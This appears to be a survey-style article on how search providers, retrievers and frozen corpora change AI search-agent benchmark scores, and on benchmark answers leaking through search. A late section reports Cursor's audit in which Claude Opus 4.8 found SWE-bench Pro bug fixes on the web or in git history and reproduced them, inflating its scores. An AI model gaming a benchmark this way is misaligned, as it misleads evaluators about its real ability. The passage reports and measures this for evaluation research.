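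The drop from 88 to 82 percent is harder to interpret than the snippet result. The harness that forced page reading used a different search strategy from the one that left it optional, and the page-reading service extracted text at a different depth. Unique also ran each configuration once, one after another, so the results include any drift between runs. The Bing comparison also mixes software versions. An early run of the assistant with Microsoft's Grounding with Bing and optional page reading scored 83.7 percent. Unique excluded it and reported a run on a later build of the assistant, which scored 3 to 5 points higher. The other providers' results with optional page reading came from the earlier build. Unique discloses this in its specification, but a reader who saw only the chart would attribute the newer build's advantage to Bing.

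### Equal scores from unequal evidence

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, found a case where an agent with better snippets did not answer more questions correctly, contrary to what Unique's snippet test suggests. They also used GPT-5.4, with a limit of ten rounds, on 100 of the Seal-Hard questions. They changed only the search API across the three arms, using the same page-reading service throughout and switching off Tavily's generated answers.

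The agent answered 25 questions correctly with Brave, 25 with Tavily and 26 with Firecrawl. Selvam and Ghosh warn that this doesn't prove that the providers are equivalent. The 95 percent interval for the difference between Brave and Tavily runs from 9 questions in Brave's favour to 9 in Tavily's, and the interval for Brave and Firecrawl is just as wide. A true gap of 7 points, like that seen by Soni and colleagues on GAIA, would fall well within either interval.

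The evidence that reached the agent differed much more clearly. A second language model judged whether each search result contained enough to establish the correct answer. Before opening any page, the agent had such a result for 30 questions with Brave and for 16 each with Tavily and Firecrawl. The interval for Brave's lead over Tavily is 4 to 24 questions, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Brave also supplied more text, with a median of 7,810 tokens of search results per question against 5,911 for Tavily and 2,704 for Firecrawl. Selvam and Ghosh can't say how much of Brave's lead comes from the extra text and how much from better retrieval. The agent opened at least one page on 65 questions with Brave, 76 with Tavily and 81 with Firecrawl.

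By their counts, a search result already supported the right answer for 30 questions with Brave and 16 with each of Tavily and Firecrawl. The agent answered 14 of the 30 correctly with Brave and 8 of the 16 with each of the others, so it used the evidence about equally well, and Brave's extra evidence came with six more correct answers. On the remaining questions it got 11 right with Brave, 17 with Tavily and 18 with Firecrawl, which cancelled Brave's lead. Part of the difference is that the agent found supporting evidence by opening pages for eight questions with Tavily and only three with each of the others. These numbers are small, and the totals might not be so close on another hundred questions.

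Correct evidence often failed to help because the search results also contained a more tempting wrong answer. One question was how many times Blake Shelton won as a coach on *The Voice* between 2015 and his departure in 2023. The answer is five, but with all three providers the agent replied nine, Shelton's lifetime total. In the Brave run, one snippet listed the five winning seasons, but others repeated the figure nine, and the agent answered without opening a page.

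An agent can also get similar totals with different search providers while solving very different sets of questions. It solved 10 of the 100 questions with all three providers, 12 with exactly two and 22 with only one. At least one provider led to a correct answer on 44 questions, compared with 26 for the best single provider. Braintrust's *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026) shows the same pattern on 1,329 questions about recent news. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.45 points higher with You.com's search than with Anthropic's built-in search, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the result differed on 198 questions, with You.com doing better on 102 and the built-in search on 96.

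Some of this turnover would occur without changing the provider, because an agent that repeated the test with the same one would also solve a somewhat different set of questions. Selvam and Ghosh ran each provider only once. A second Brave run would have given a baseline for the 22 questions on which Brave and Tavily disagreed. The total of 44 solved questions is also partly a result of having three attempts.

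The order of the runs is another weakness. On the morning of 17 May 2026, the researchers ran all the questions with Brave, then all of them with Tavily, then all of them with Firecrawl. The web is unlikely to have changed much in a little over two hours, but a brief slowdown of the model or the page reader would have affected only one provider's results. Sending each question to all three providers before the next would have spread such problems evenly.

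### Why Tavily wins one test and loses another

Three of these sources include both Brave and Tavily, so that pair is the best place to look for reasons for the disagreement. The intervals below assume independent runs, except for Seal-Hard, where Selvam and Ghosh compared results question by question. The DeepSearchQA interval assumes the largest variance its scoring allows.

| Benchmark | Published | Model | Brave | Tavily | Tavily minus Brave (95% interval) |
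|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA validation | June 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.0 | 64.2 | +7 (−3 to +18) |
| Seal-Hard sample | July 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 25 | 25 | 0 (−9 to +9) |
| DeepSearchQA | August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 62 | 74 | +12 (+8 to +16) |
| BrowseComp, hard subset | August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 67 | 59 | −8 (−17 to +1) |
| AA-Omniscience | August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 65 | 64 | −1 (−6 to +4) |

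The intervals resolve much of the apparent contradiction. Only DeepSearchQA shows a clear difference between the two providers, and it favours Tavily, even though Tavily came second to last on the overall index. The GAIA result is compatible both with no difference and with one as large as that on DeepSearchQA.

The type of question does matter, however. Tavily's advantage on DeepSearchQA and its disadvantage on BrowseComp are 20 points apart, with a standard error of about 5, and the model, harness and settings were the same in both. DeepSearchQA tests whether an agent can collect many items, and BrowseComp tests whether it can find one obscure fact. A provider could be good at the first and poor at the second, although the scoring rules also differ, because only DeepSearchQA gives partial credit. Parallel reports a similar contrast from its own tests in September 2026. Tavily matched Parallel's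 fast setting on the short factual questions of SimpleQA Verified, at 94 percent, but had the lowest score of four providers on BrowseComp with the stronger of two agents. This result is worth checking, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Parallel competes with Tavily. Parallel also used only 50 BrowseComp questions, so the gap between Tavily's 66 percent and the leaders' 74 percent is four questions.

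Tavily's generated answers are the most plausible reason for its good result on GAIA. Soni and colleagues let the agent see them, while Selvam and Ghosh switched them off and found no lead for Tavily. Artificial Analysis doesn't list them among its settings. But the model, questions, harness and date also changed between these tests, so comparing them can't show that generated answers caused the difference. A direct test would run the same agent through Tavily twice, once with generated answers on and once with them off.

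Tavily also changed its output between these tests, switching in July 2026 from one summary per page to several passages. Soni and colleagues published before the switch, and Selvam and Ghosh collected their data two months before it. The index came out a month after it, so it probably tested the new version. Brave's results may also have changed over the same period.

The harnesses also differed in how much chance they gave an agent to recover from a poor search. The Seal-Hard agent averaged between two and three searches per question, while the Search Index agent made nine or more in most of the configurations for which the firm gave figures at launch. More searches can make up for a weak first result, as the Unique test suggests, but they also mean that the provider's strengths and weaknesses affect the agent more often. Question difficulty matters too. No provider led to a correct answer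 on 56 of the 100 Seal-Hard questions, so all of the difference between providers came from the other 44.

Anyone comparing models can avoid having to choose the best search provider by giving every model the same one. The search test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of factual accuracy, gives every model the Brave Search API and an identical description of the tool, because performance depends so heavily on the search tool. The ranking may still hold only for that backend. GPT-5.6 Luna gained 10 points when Artificial Analysis moved from Brave's web search to Brave's LLM context product, and a model that reads long results less well might gain only 2. Testing a provider swap on a single model can't show whether the gain differs between models.

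## Several models or methods, each tested on several backends

Testing several models on each backend can show whether a better backend helps them all equally. Each extra model raises the bill for live search, so most of the evidence comes from frozen corpora, where researchers change only the retriever (the algorithm that picks and ranks documents for a query).

### Building BrowseComp-Plus

The largest published experiment of this kind uses BrowseComp-Plus, the frozen version of BrowseComp. The original benchmark supplies questions and answers but not the supporting pages. To find those pages, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each question and its answer, and asked it to list every clue in the question with a web page that confirms it. They excluded 124 of the 1,266 questions because o3 returned nothing usable, and 137 more because pages were missing.

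Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the other 1,005. They had to mark the passage that supported each clue and confirm that the documents together were enough to answer the whole question. If something was missing, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. In the end, 830 questions passed. They have an average of 6.1 supporting documents each, including 2.9 that contain the answer.

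A search test also needs documents that look relevant but don't help. To collect these, the team had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler searches, ran them through Google and saved up to 100 results for each. After duplicates were removed, these results made up most of the 100,195 documents, which average about 5,200 words.

When students rechecked samples of each other's work, they agreed more than 80 percent of the time. In a more reassuring test of the finished collection, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5 percent of the questions correctly when given all the supporting documents at once. People reviewed the questions it missed and concluded that the documents were sufficient and the model had reasoned badly. When GPT-4.1 had to find the documents itself by keyword search, it scored 14.6 percent, so most of its failures there came from not finding the evidence.

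### Ten models and two retrievers

The keyword method was BM25, a long-established formula that scores documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. Its main rival was Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network that turns the query and each document into a list of numbers and returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. It can match a document that shares no words with the query. Chen and colleagues published these scores in August 2025:

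| Model | BM25 (%) | Qwen3-Embedding-8B (%) | Gain (points) | Searches per question with BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.90 | 70.12 | 14.2 | 23.2 |
| o3 | 49.28 | 63.49 | 14.2 | 25.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.67 | 42.89 | 14.2 | 19.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.04 | 28.67 | 9.6 | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.54 | 36.14 | 20.6 | 11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.54 | 33.01 | 17.5 | 10.6 |
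| GPT-4.1 | 14.58 | 35.42 | 20.8 | 10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.34 | 36.75 | 22.4 | 10.0 |
| SearchR1-32B | 3.86 | 10.36 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.49 | 10.36 | 6.9 | 0.9 |

Every model scored higher with the neural retriever, by 6.5 to 22.4 points. The two weakest models gained the fewest points, but their scores nearly tripled, while GPT-5's rose by only a quarter. A change in the models' ranking is better evidence than unequal gains that the backend affects the comparison, because the ranking is the same whether gains are measured in points or ratios.

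The top three models kept their ranks when the retriever changed from BM25 to the neural one, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from fourth to eighth and Claude Sonnet 4 rose from eighth to fourth. Gemini led Sonnet by 39 questions with BM25 and trailed it by 67 with the neural retriever. If the runs were independent, those gaps are 2.6 and 3.5 standard errors. Sonnet gained 12.8 points more than Gemini from the change, with a standard error of 2.9.

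However, ten models make 45 pairs, and this pair stands out because its reversal is the largest. A fair threshold for the most extreme of 45 results is about 3.3 standard errors. The difference in gains is well above that, at 4.4 standard errors, but Gemini's lead with BM25 is below it. Sonnet almost certainly benefits more from the better retriever, but it is less certain that Gemini is better than Sonnet with keyword search.

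Most of the other reversals are small enough that they could easily come from chance. GPT-4.1 beat Sonnet by two questions with BM25 and lost to it by 11 with the neural retriever, and Opus and Sonnet swapped places by similarly narrow margins. Only Gemini's reversals with Sonnet and GPT-4.1 exceed two standard errors on both retrievers.

Gemini may have gained little because it made few searches, about six per question with the neural retriever compared with Sonnet's nine. The share of supporting documents retrieved rose from 21 to 47 percent for Sonnet, but only from 23 to 35 percent for Gemini. The number of searches can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4.1 received about as much of the evidence as Gemini (37 percent) and still scored nearly 7 points higher. GPT-5 and o3 made more than 20 searches per question and found most of the evidence even with BM25, which left less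 for the better retriever to find.

These gaps are large enough to mislead anyone who compares scores from different papers. Suppose one team reports 35.4 percent for GPT-4.1 with the neural retriever, and another reports 28.7 percent for gpt-oss-120B with BM25. GPT-4.1 would seem almost 7 points better, but when both models use the same retriever, it scores 14 points lower with BM25 and 7 points lower with the neural retriever.

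Some effects carry over from one retriever to another. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a setting for how long they reason before they act. Raising it from low to high added 19.2 points to the 120B model's score with BM25 and 18.0 with the neural retriever. For the 20B model, the gains were 17.0 and 21.2 points. The difference between retrievers is not clearly larger than noise for either model, and a team using either retriever would have found that more reasoning helps.

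### Scores in late 2026

The table shows how much the retriever affected the scores of 2025 models. Current scores are much higher. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with three harnesses on the same 830 questions. GPT-5.4 scored between 84.7 and 94.9 percent, depending on the harness. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, reached 87.1 percent with the best harness. That is 17 points above GPT-5's best score in 2025, but the retriever and harness had also changed.

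GPT-5.4 scores 94.9 percent on BrowseComp-Plus and misses only 42 questions, so a better retriever could add 5 points at most. A future crossed experiment on this benchmark may therefore find that the backend has little effect on the best models only because their scores have little room to rise.

Vuong and colleagues also used two harder benchmarks with larger collections. Their own harness, CORE, outscored a rival called OpenResearcher by more as the collection grew. With GPT-5.4, its lead was 3.5 points on BrowseComp-Plus, 8.6 on 6 million Wikipedia articles and 12.3 on 553 million web documents. Careful retrieval may plausibly matter more in a bigger collection, but the questions changed along with the documents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the backend. The largest collection also had only 57 questions, so the 12.3-point lead there is a difference of seven questions.

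### One harness gain, measured four ways

A crossed experiment can also compare methods. *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) tests two harnesses on a live and a frozen backend, and reports all four scores. Its 380 tasks require both database queries and web searches. In one task, the agent must query a database of website visits to identify a country, Bhutan, then search the web for an ethnic group there that fits several clues.

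Both harnesses ran the same model, Qwen3.5-397B. In smolagents, a single agent does all the work, while in MiroFlow a main agent hands parts of it to others. Each harness tried every task eight times on each backend. The scores below are Pass@8, the percentage of tasks that the agent solved at least once in eight attempts:

| Harness | Live web | Frozen corpus | Live minus frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
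| smolagents | 58.95 | 56.58 | 2.4 |
| MiroFlow | 66.32 | 63.42 | 2.9 |
| Gain from MiroFlow | 7.4 | 6.8 | 0.5 |

MiroFlow scores about 7 points higher than smolagents on either backend. A team that tested smolagents on the live web and MiroFlow on the frozen corpus would have reported a gain of 63.42 − 58.95, or 4.5 points. With the backends swapped, the gain would have been 66.32 − 56.58, or 9.7 points. Changing the backend moves each system's score by less than 3 points, but the second mixed comparison gives more than twice the gain of the first.

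The interaction, in the bottom right cell, is 0.5 points, or two tasks out of 380. Its 95 percent interval runs from about −9 to +10 points if the results are independent, so the small estimate is not strong evidence that the gain carries over. The interaction could be as large as the gain itself. Matching the results task by task would probably narrow the interval.

The gain also depends on the success metric. By Avg@8, the average success rate over the eight attempts, smolagents scored 32.8 percent on the live web and 32.4 percent on the frozen corpus, while MiroFlow scored 32.4 and 32.8 percent. MiroFlow solved a wider range of tasks but was no more likely to succeed on any one attempt. The one-hour time limit may have lowered its average. With the frozen corpus, 41.3 percent of MiroFlow's attempts at the 120 hardest tasks hit the limit, compared with 16.7 percent for smolagents.

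The backends differed in more than whether their documents were live or frozen, so the small gap between them doesn't isolate that effect. The live version searched Google and could open any page. The frozen version searched Wikipedia and a stored sample of the web, and cut each snippet to only 100 characters. But the researchers had written the tasks from those stored documents, so the evidence was sure to be there. This advantage may have largely offset the frozen version's limits.

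### A training gain on Wikipedia and on Google

*Search-E1* (Liang, Ma and Chen, 2026) compares a training method with reinforcement learning alone on two backends. The method alternates ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, with rounds in which the model learns from the search queries of its own successful attempts. The tests used a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and four sets of questions that take several steps to answer.

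With a 2018 copy of Wikipedia as the backend, the new method raised the average score from 36.7 to 38.2 percent, a gain of 1.5 points. With Google, the score rose from 37.2 to 38.9 percent, a gain of 1.7 points. Testing the baseline on one backend and the new method on the other would again have distorted the result, giving a gain of 1.0 points if the baseline used Google or 2.2 points if it used Wikipedia.

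The near-equal gains are encouraging but imprecise. When Liang and colleagues repeated their main experiment with three random seeds, the average score over seven question sets had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.7 points. If each of the four scores in the backend comparison comes from one run and varies as much, the difference between the two gains has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The true gain could be a point or two larger on one backend than on the other.

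Each agent had also trained with the backend it used in the test, either Google or Wikipedia. The experiment therefore shows that the training recipe works on both backends. It didn't test how a trained agent performs after its search provider shuts down and the team switches to another, which Chen and colleagues list as an open question.

### When keyword search wins

On BrowseComp-Plus, the neural retriever beat BM25 for all ten models, but two studies from 2026 show that this advantage does not hold in general.

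Tsymboi, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *T-Search*, trained an agent that only gathers evidence and leaves the answer to another model. They kept the agent fixed and swapped the retriever underneath it. The measure is Recall@10, the percentage of the known supporting evidence that appears among the ten items the agent finally selects. These are four of their seven benchmarks:

| Backend | BrowseComp-Plus | Seal-Hard | SynthComp (English) | TRuST (Russian) |
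|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B with reranking | 75.0 | 64.8 | 62.7 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (default) | 65.4 | 61.2 | 54.5 | 43.9 |
| Jina v5 text-small | 60.5 | 62.5 | 56.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 51.7 | 56.8 | 54.7 | 37.0 |
| BM25 | 39.5 | 55.3 | 66.9 | 49.2 |

BM25 was the worst backend on BrowseComp-Plus, 26 points below the default. On SynthComp, a set of machine-written questions, it was the best, 12 points above the default. It also came first on TRuST, a set of human-written Russian questions, though only just ahead of the version with reranking, in which a second model reorders the results. Averaged over all seven benchmarks, BM25 is 5 points below the default, which is far from its result on either BrowseComp-Plus or SynthComp.

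The result on SynthComp may be due to how its makers chose the questions. They used the default retriever to look for shortcuts and removed questions whose evidence was too easy to pick out, so the remaining questions may be unusually hard for that retriever. This wouldn't explain the result on TRuST, whose writers checked their questions with ordinary web searches and GPT-5.4. The experiment measures evidence, not answers, and because it involves a single agent, it can't show whether the ranking of agents would change.

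*SAGE* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a bigger advantage for keyword search. Its corpus holds about 200,000 scientific papers, and each of 600 questions describes one paper by its publication details, its figures and the works it cites. The open research agent DR Tulu identified the right paper 75.8 percent of the time with BM25 keyword search, compared with 46.9 percent with the neural retriever gte-Qwen2-7B and 38.7 percent with ReasonIR, a neural retriever built for queries that require reasoning. On another 600 questions, which ask for a list of relevant papers, BM25 and gte-Qwen2-7B performed about equally.

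These results differ from those on BrowseComp-Plus even when the agent is the same. SearchR1-32B scored higher with ReasonIR on BrowseComp-Plus (9.4 percent, versus 3.9 percent with BM25), but higher with BM25 on the SAGE questions that describe a single paper (35.0 percent, versus 12.9 percent with ReasonIR).

Hu and colleagues suggest several causes. The papers in their collection are about twice as long as the BrowseComp-Plus documents, and the useful details can be anywhere in them, whereas on BrowseComp-Plus the answer is usually near the top. Chen and colleagues let the neural retriever read only the first 4,096 tokens of each document, which may have helped it by screening out irrelevant text. DR Tulu also tends to write keyword queries, which suit BM25.

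The last of these can't be the main cause, since SearchR1-32B writes its queries in ordinary sentences and still did far better with BM25. The wording of the questions may matter more. The published example quotes the full titles of works that the target paper cites. Those titles should appear word for word in the paper's reference list, where a keyword search can find them.

SAGE also includes a method whose gain depends heavily on the backend. The team added publication details and eight keywords chosen by a language model to the top of every stored paper. With BM25, this raised DR Tulu's score by 8.2 points, or 3.6 standard errors if the runs are independent. The same change added 0.9 points with gte-Qwen2 and 1.7 with ReasonIR, both well within the noise. A team that tested this only with ReasonIR would probably have dropped it. Vuong and colleagues mention another method, which replaces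 an agent's older search results with placeholders to save space. Its effect on accuracy depends on both the agent and the retriever.

### What frozen corpora can't show

On the live web, an agent has to cope with pages that change, time out, block automated readers or move to a new address. A test on stored documents has none of these problems, so it doesn't measure how well an agent recovers from them.

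Scores on a frozen corpus also don't predict scores on the live web. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 59.9 percent with Google's search API, compared with 55.9 percent with BM25 and 70.1 percent with the neural retriever. The differences are much larger in SAGE, where DR Tulu found the right paper for 42.0 percent of questions on the live web and 75.8 percent in the frozen collection with BM25. GPT-5 scored 71.7 percent on the live web. Comparing that with DR Tulu's frozen score would make the open agent seem better, although it was about 30 points behind GPT-5 when both searched the live web.

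The size of the collection also matters. Chen and colleagues retested their two weakest agents after adding millions of pages from a public web dataset to BrowseComp-Plus. By their own counts, the collection grew from 100,195 documents to 9.8 million, nearly a hundredfold, although they describe it as ten times larger. They conclude that the ranking of retrievers and agents held up, and the neural retriever did stay ahead of BM25. But for Qwen3-32B, its lead shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7, a drop of about three standard errors. Nobody has published the same test for the stronger agents, so their 14-point and 20-point gains may also depend on the collection being small.

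The hardest gap to measure comes from documents that nobody collected. BrowseComp-Plus omits 436 of the original BrowseComp questions, about a third, and these are probably not a random sample. They include questions for which o3 found no evidence or a page wouldn't download, and such questions may be hard for agents too. By contrast, the 553-million-document collection that Vuong and colleagues used came from a web dataset built without BrowseComp in mind. Its makers kept only the 57 BrowseComp-Plus questions for which they could support every step of the reasoning from that dataset.

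For the remaining questions, the collection reflects how o3 searches and what Google returns. o3 found most of the supporting pages and was later one of the ten models tested, so the stored evidence may suit its searches slightly better than those of the other nine. An agent that searches less conventionally is at a disadvantage. On the live web, it might reach the answer through a local newspaper or an old forum thread. If o3, Google and the students all missed that page, the same search won't find it in the frozen corpus, and the agent's score falls for a reason that has little to do with its ability.

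## Blocking pages to see what the backend contributes

Frozen corpora lack some pages by accident, but researchers can also remove pages on purpose. They keep the model and the questions the same, block some of the pages the agent's tools can reach, and measure how far the score falls. A search provider's index contains both pages with evidence the agent needs and pages where somebody has posted the benchmark's answers. Either kind can raise the score, and the score alone doesn't show which one helped.

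### Benchmark answers on Hugging Face

Search-time contamination occurs when an agent's search turns up the test question together with its answer. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, looked for it in three search agents from Perplexity. They tested the agents on SimpleQA, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, 2,500 questions written by experts). The agents reached copies of these benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, for about 3.4 percent of HLE questions, 1 percent of SimpleQA questions and 2 to 4 percent of GPQA questions. HLE's makers had restricted access to their dataset, but other users had uploaded open copies.

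The agents scored higher on these HLE questions than on the rest, by more than 10 points for one agent and 20 for another. The leaked questions might have been easier, so the researchers reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by "approximately 15%".

That could mean a fall of 15 percentage points or a relative fall of 15 percent, such as from 40 percent to 34. The first is much more likely, because the chart plots the difference between two accuracies and the text uses a percent sign for other gaps in points. (The abstract of the later workshop version, also titled *Search-Time Data Contamination*, mentions the drop without giving a figure.) The effect on a whole benchmark is the share of leaked questions multiplied by the fall in accuracy on them. If the fall on HLE was 15 points, the leaks added 0.034 × 15, or about half a point, to the full score.

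Half a point is small next to what search contributes. Perplexity's Deep Research agent scored roughly three times as high on HLE with search as without it, and blocking Hugging Face removed only a little of that gain. Limiting the search to pages from before HLE's release had a more noticeable effect on this agent. The excluded pages may have contained other leaks but also useful evidence, and the test can't separate the effects of losing each. The date filter also depends on information that some pages lack.

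The leaks also depended on the search tool. When Han and colleagues tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with those companies' own search tools, the tools almost never returned a Hugging Face link. The researchers suspect that several of these tools can't read the site's dataset previews. An agent using such a tool would have had a slightly lower but more accurate HLE score.

### Leaks don't help every agent equally

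Blocking leaks lowers some agents' BrowseComp scores far more than others'. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) blocked known benchmark hosts, links that contain a benchmark's name and searches for such names. They counted a run as leaked only if the agent had sought benchmark material and a language model confirmed that the retrieved text matched the question.

| Agent | Leaked runs (%) | Accuracy on leaked runs, before and after blocking (%) | Overall score, before and after blocking (%) |
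|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1 | 77.8 → 51.9 | 71.3 → 70.8 |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8 | 86.9 → 75.4 | 70.2 → 69.6 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3 | 89.1 → 62.2 | 68.6 → 65.9 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3 | 81.0 → 76.2 | 64.2 → 64.1 |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2 | 91.6 → 46.5 | 63.4 → 58.3 |

Apodex-mini led Agents-A1 by 0.8 points before the blocking and by 5.8 points after it. The order of the five agents stayed the same, but Pang and colleagues were also promoting their own agent, Glasseeker-9B, which scored 61.6 percent. That is lower than Agents-A1's score with the leaks but higher than its score without them. They restricted the agents' access to local files when they blocked the web pages, so the drops in score don't measure the effect of blocking web pages alone.

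An agent may find a leaked answer that it didn't need. In one example, an agent searched for a question's exact wording and found a dataset record with the answer, but it had already worked out the same answer from independent sources. Marking every leaked question wrong will therefore overstate how much the leaks raised the score.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a rerun that avoids this. Anthropic found 11 leaked BrowseComp answers in a multi-agent test, extended its blocklist and reran those questions. Eight of the 11 answers were still right, and the score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. In the same kind of rerun for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5 of 11 stayed right. But for the single-agent versions of both tests, Anthropic marked the newly found leaked answers wrong without a rerun, which probably made those corrections too large.

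Leak rates can be even less informative on easy questions. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial agents 100 questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and its answer in 60 cases, Step Deep Research in 9 and Valyu Deep Research in none. Yet Gemini scored 99 percent with search and 97 percent without, so the leaks can't have added much.

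Both the models and the search backends differed, but Valyu's results on a second benchmark suggest that its index was at least part of the reason for its clean record. Valyu appears to draw on curated sources, such as the biomedical database PubMed, that don't usually reprint exam questions. A provider that looks clean on one benchmark can still leak heavily on another. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts, Wang and colleagues' appendix reports leaks for 65 of 100 questions, while their main text gives 78 percent.

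### Bug fixes copied from the web

Coding benchmarks can leak answers too. SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual consist of real bugs that developers of public software projects have already fixed. An agent with internet access can look up the fix. The agent may also find the fix in the project's git history, the record of changes to the code, if the test environment includes changes made after the bug report.

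Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes tests that Cursor, the maker of an AI coding tool, published in 2026. A second agent read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. In 57 percent of them, Opus found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost exactly, and in 9 percent it took the fix from the git history. Cursor then reran the benchmark with the old history removed and internet access blocked, except for downloads of software packages. Scores fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent for Opus 4.8 and from 74.7 to 54.0 percent for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5.

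Opus lost only 14 points, although it had retrieved the fix in 63 percent of its successful runs, or about 55 percent of all tasks. It could apparently have solved about three quarters of those bugs without looking them up.

Cursor changed two things at once, so the rerun can't show how many points came from the web and how many from the git history. The audit suggests that the web mattered more for Opus, but Jain gives no breakdown for Composer. Blocking internet access also removes documentation that programmers normally consult, so part of the drop in scores may come from losing that documentation. Part of the problem was avoidable, because SWE-bench's maintainers had already removed later changes from their environments and Cursor was using older copies.

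Cursor has some interest in the result, because it promotes a benchmark of its own built from private code. On the other hand, Composer had the largest fall of any model on SWE-bench Pro, which is hardly good advertising. These are some of the results on SWE-bench Multilingual:

| Model | Standard run (%) | Restricted run (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2 | 82.0 | 9.1 |
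| Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0 | 75.2 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3 | 76.1 | 0.3 |

With open access, Opus 4.8 beats Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points. In the restricted runs it leads by 6, so more than half of the apparent progress between the two versions depended on open access. Composer 2.5 goes from 3 points ahead of Opus 4.6 to more than 4 points behind it. The Composer 2.5 gaps are small enough that they may be partly noise, but the drop in Opus 4.8's lead is harder to dismiss as noise.

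Prompts also affect how much an agent copies. Cursor saw more attempts to look up answers when it told the model to work without stopping. A team that tests such an instruction with open internet access could easily mistake extra copying for better programming.

### When the evidence is missing

Removing the evidence can lower scores more than removing the search tool. In *LiveBrowseComp*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on the frozen BrowseComp-Plus collection after deleting every document that supported a correct answer. The agents could still search, but they found only irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. The researchers compared the results with the same models' scores without tools. A question counted as solved if the model got it right at least once in four attempts.

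All six models did worse with the useless search than with no search. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5 to 8.0 percent and Kimi K2.6 from 25.5 to 2.3 percent. The average fell from 26.1 to 6.2 percent.

Fan and colleagues attribute this to how the agents search. They traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model they examined, more than half of the queries drew on information the model had produced itself rather than found in earlier search results, and the share grew as the search went on. On this account, the agent starts with a guess from memory and looks for a page that confirms it. If it finds none, it should either keep the guess as the best answer available or follow up something else in the results. Instead, the agents often reworded the failed query, and the hard negatives drew them away from correct guesses. Even when a search returned a supporting document,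 they used it less than a third of the time.

The instructions may explain some of the fall. Without tools, the models were instructed to make their "best educated guess" and commit to it, while the default search prompt instructed them to avoid "unsupported speculation". Models that followed these instructions would guess more often without tools, and on hard questions some of those guesses would be right. Kimi K2.6 had a different search prompt and also fell steeply, so the default wording can't explain all of it. MiniMax reached 73 percent on BrowseComp with working search tools, so its search setup didn't stop it from answering when it found support. To measure how much the prompt matters when support is missing, the researchers would have to give the same instructions about guessing with and without tools.

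The experiment still shows that a model can score lower with search than without it. If a provider lacks the right pages, an agent can miss questions that it would have answered correctly from memory. No real index is likely to lack every supporting page, and all the providers that Artificial Analysis tested scored far above its no-search baseline. But gaps in an index can hurt some models more than others. MiniMax led the next-best model by 19 points without tools and trailed GLM 5.1 by 1.4 points when the supporting pages were blocked. Fan and colleagues used one search provider for their live benchmark, and acknowledge that a model's apparent search ability may partly reflect that provider's coverage.

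### What filters catch and miss

The same agent can therefore score differently with two search providers because only one indexes Hugging Face, or because only one removes benchmark pages from its results. In a test of search quality, the provider with fewer leaks can score lower even if it finds real evidence more reliably. Using the same blocklist in every arm reduces the problem, but only for the leaks it catches.

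Artificial Analysis filters out leaked benchmark data before the model sees it. It checks the address, title and snippet of each search result, and then the text of any page the agent opens. It looks for known locations of benchmark data and for canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that a benchmark's makers put in their files so that others can recognise copies. The filter drops any result it flags. If it doesn't fetch a replacement, the agent gets only seven results when a provider returns three leaks among ten.

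OpenAI's built-in search has weaker protection because Artificial Analysis can only give it a list of sites to avoid. A copy on an unlisted site could still appear in the search results, even if it contained a canary string.

Filtering by canary string also misses some copies. Han and colleagues found that some people had removed the strings before re-uploading HLE and GPQA. Answers also leak outside datasets. Pang and colleagues found BrowseComp answers in the case studies of research papers, in another agent's published logs, and in a GitHub post that corrected the spelling of an official answer. If a search provider summarises such a page in its own words, the summary may include the answer without any text that a filter would recognise.

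A broader filter risks blocking legitimate evidence. Wang and colleagues looked for benchmark pages in an open research agent's search results using a long list of suspicious web addresses, including any with words such as "quiz" or "test". Blocking everything on the list would have removed search results for 401 of MedQA's 1,273 questions, but the agent retrieved an explicit answer for only 34 of them. Checking the page text with a language model is more precise, but it found only 83 percent of the leaks in a hand-labelled sample.

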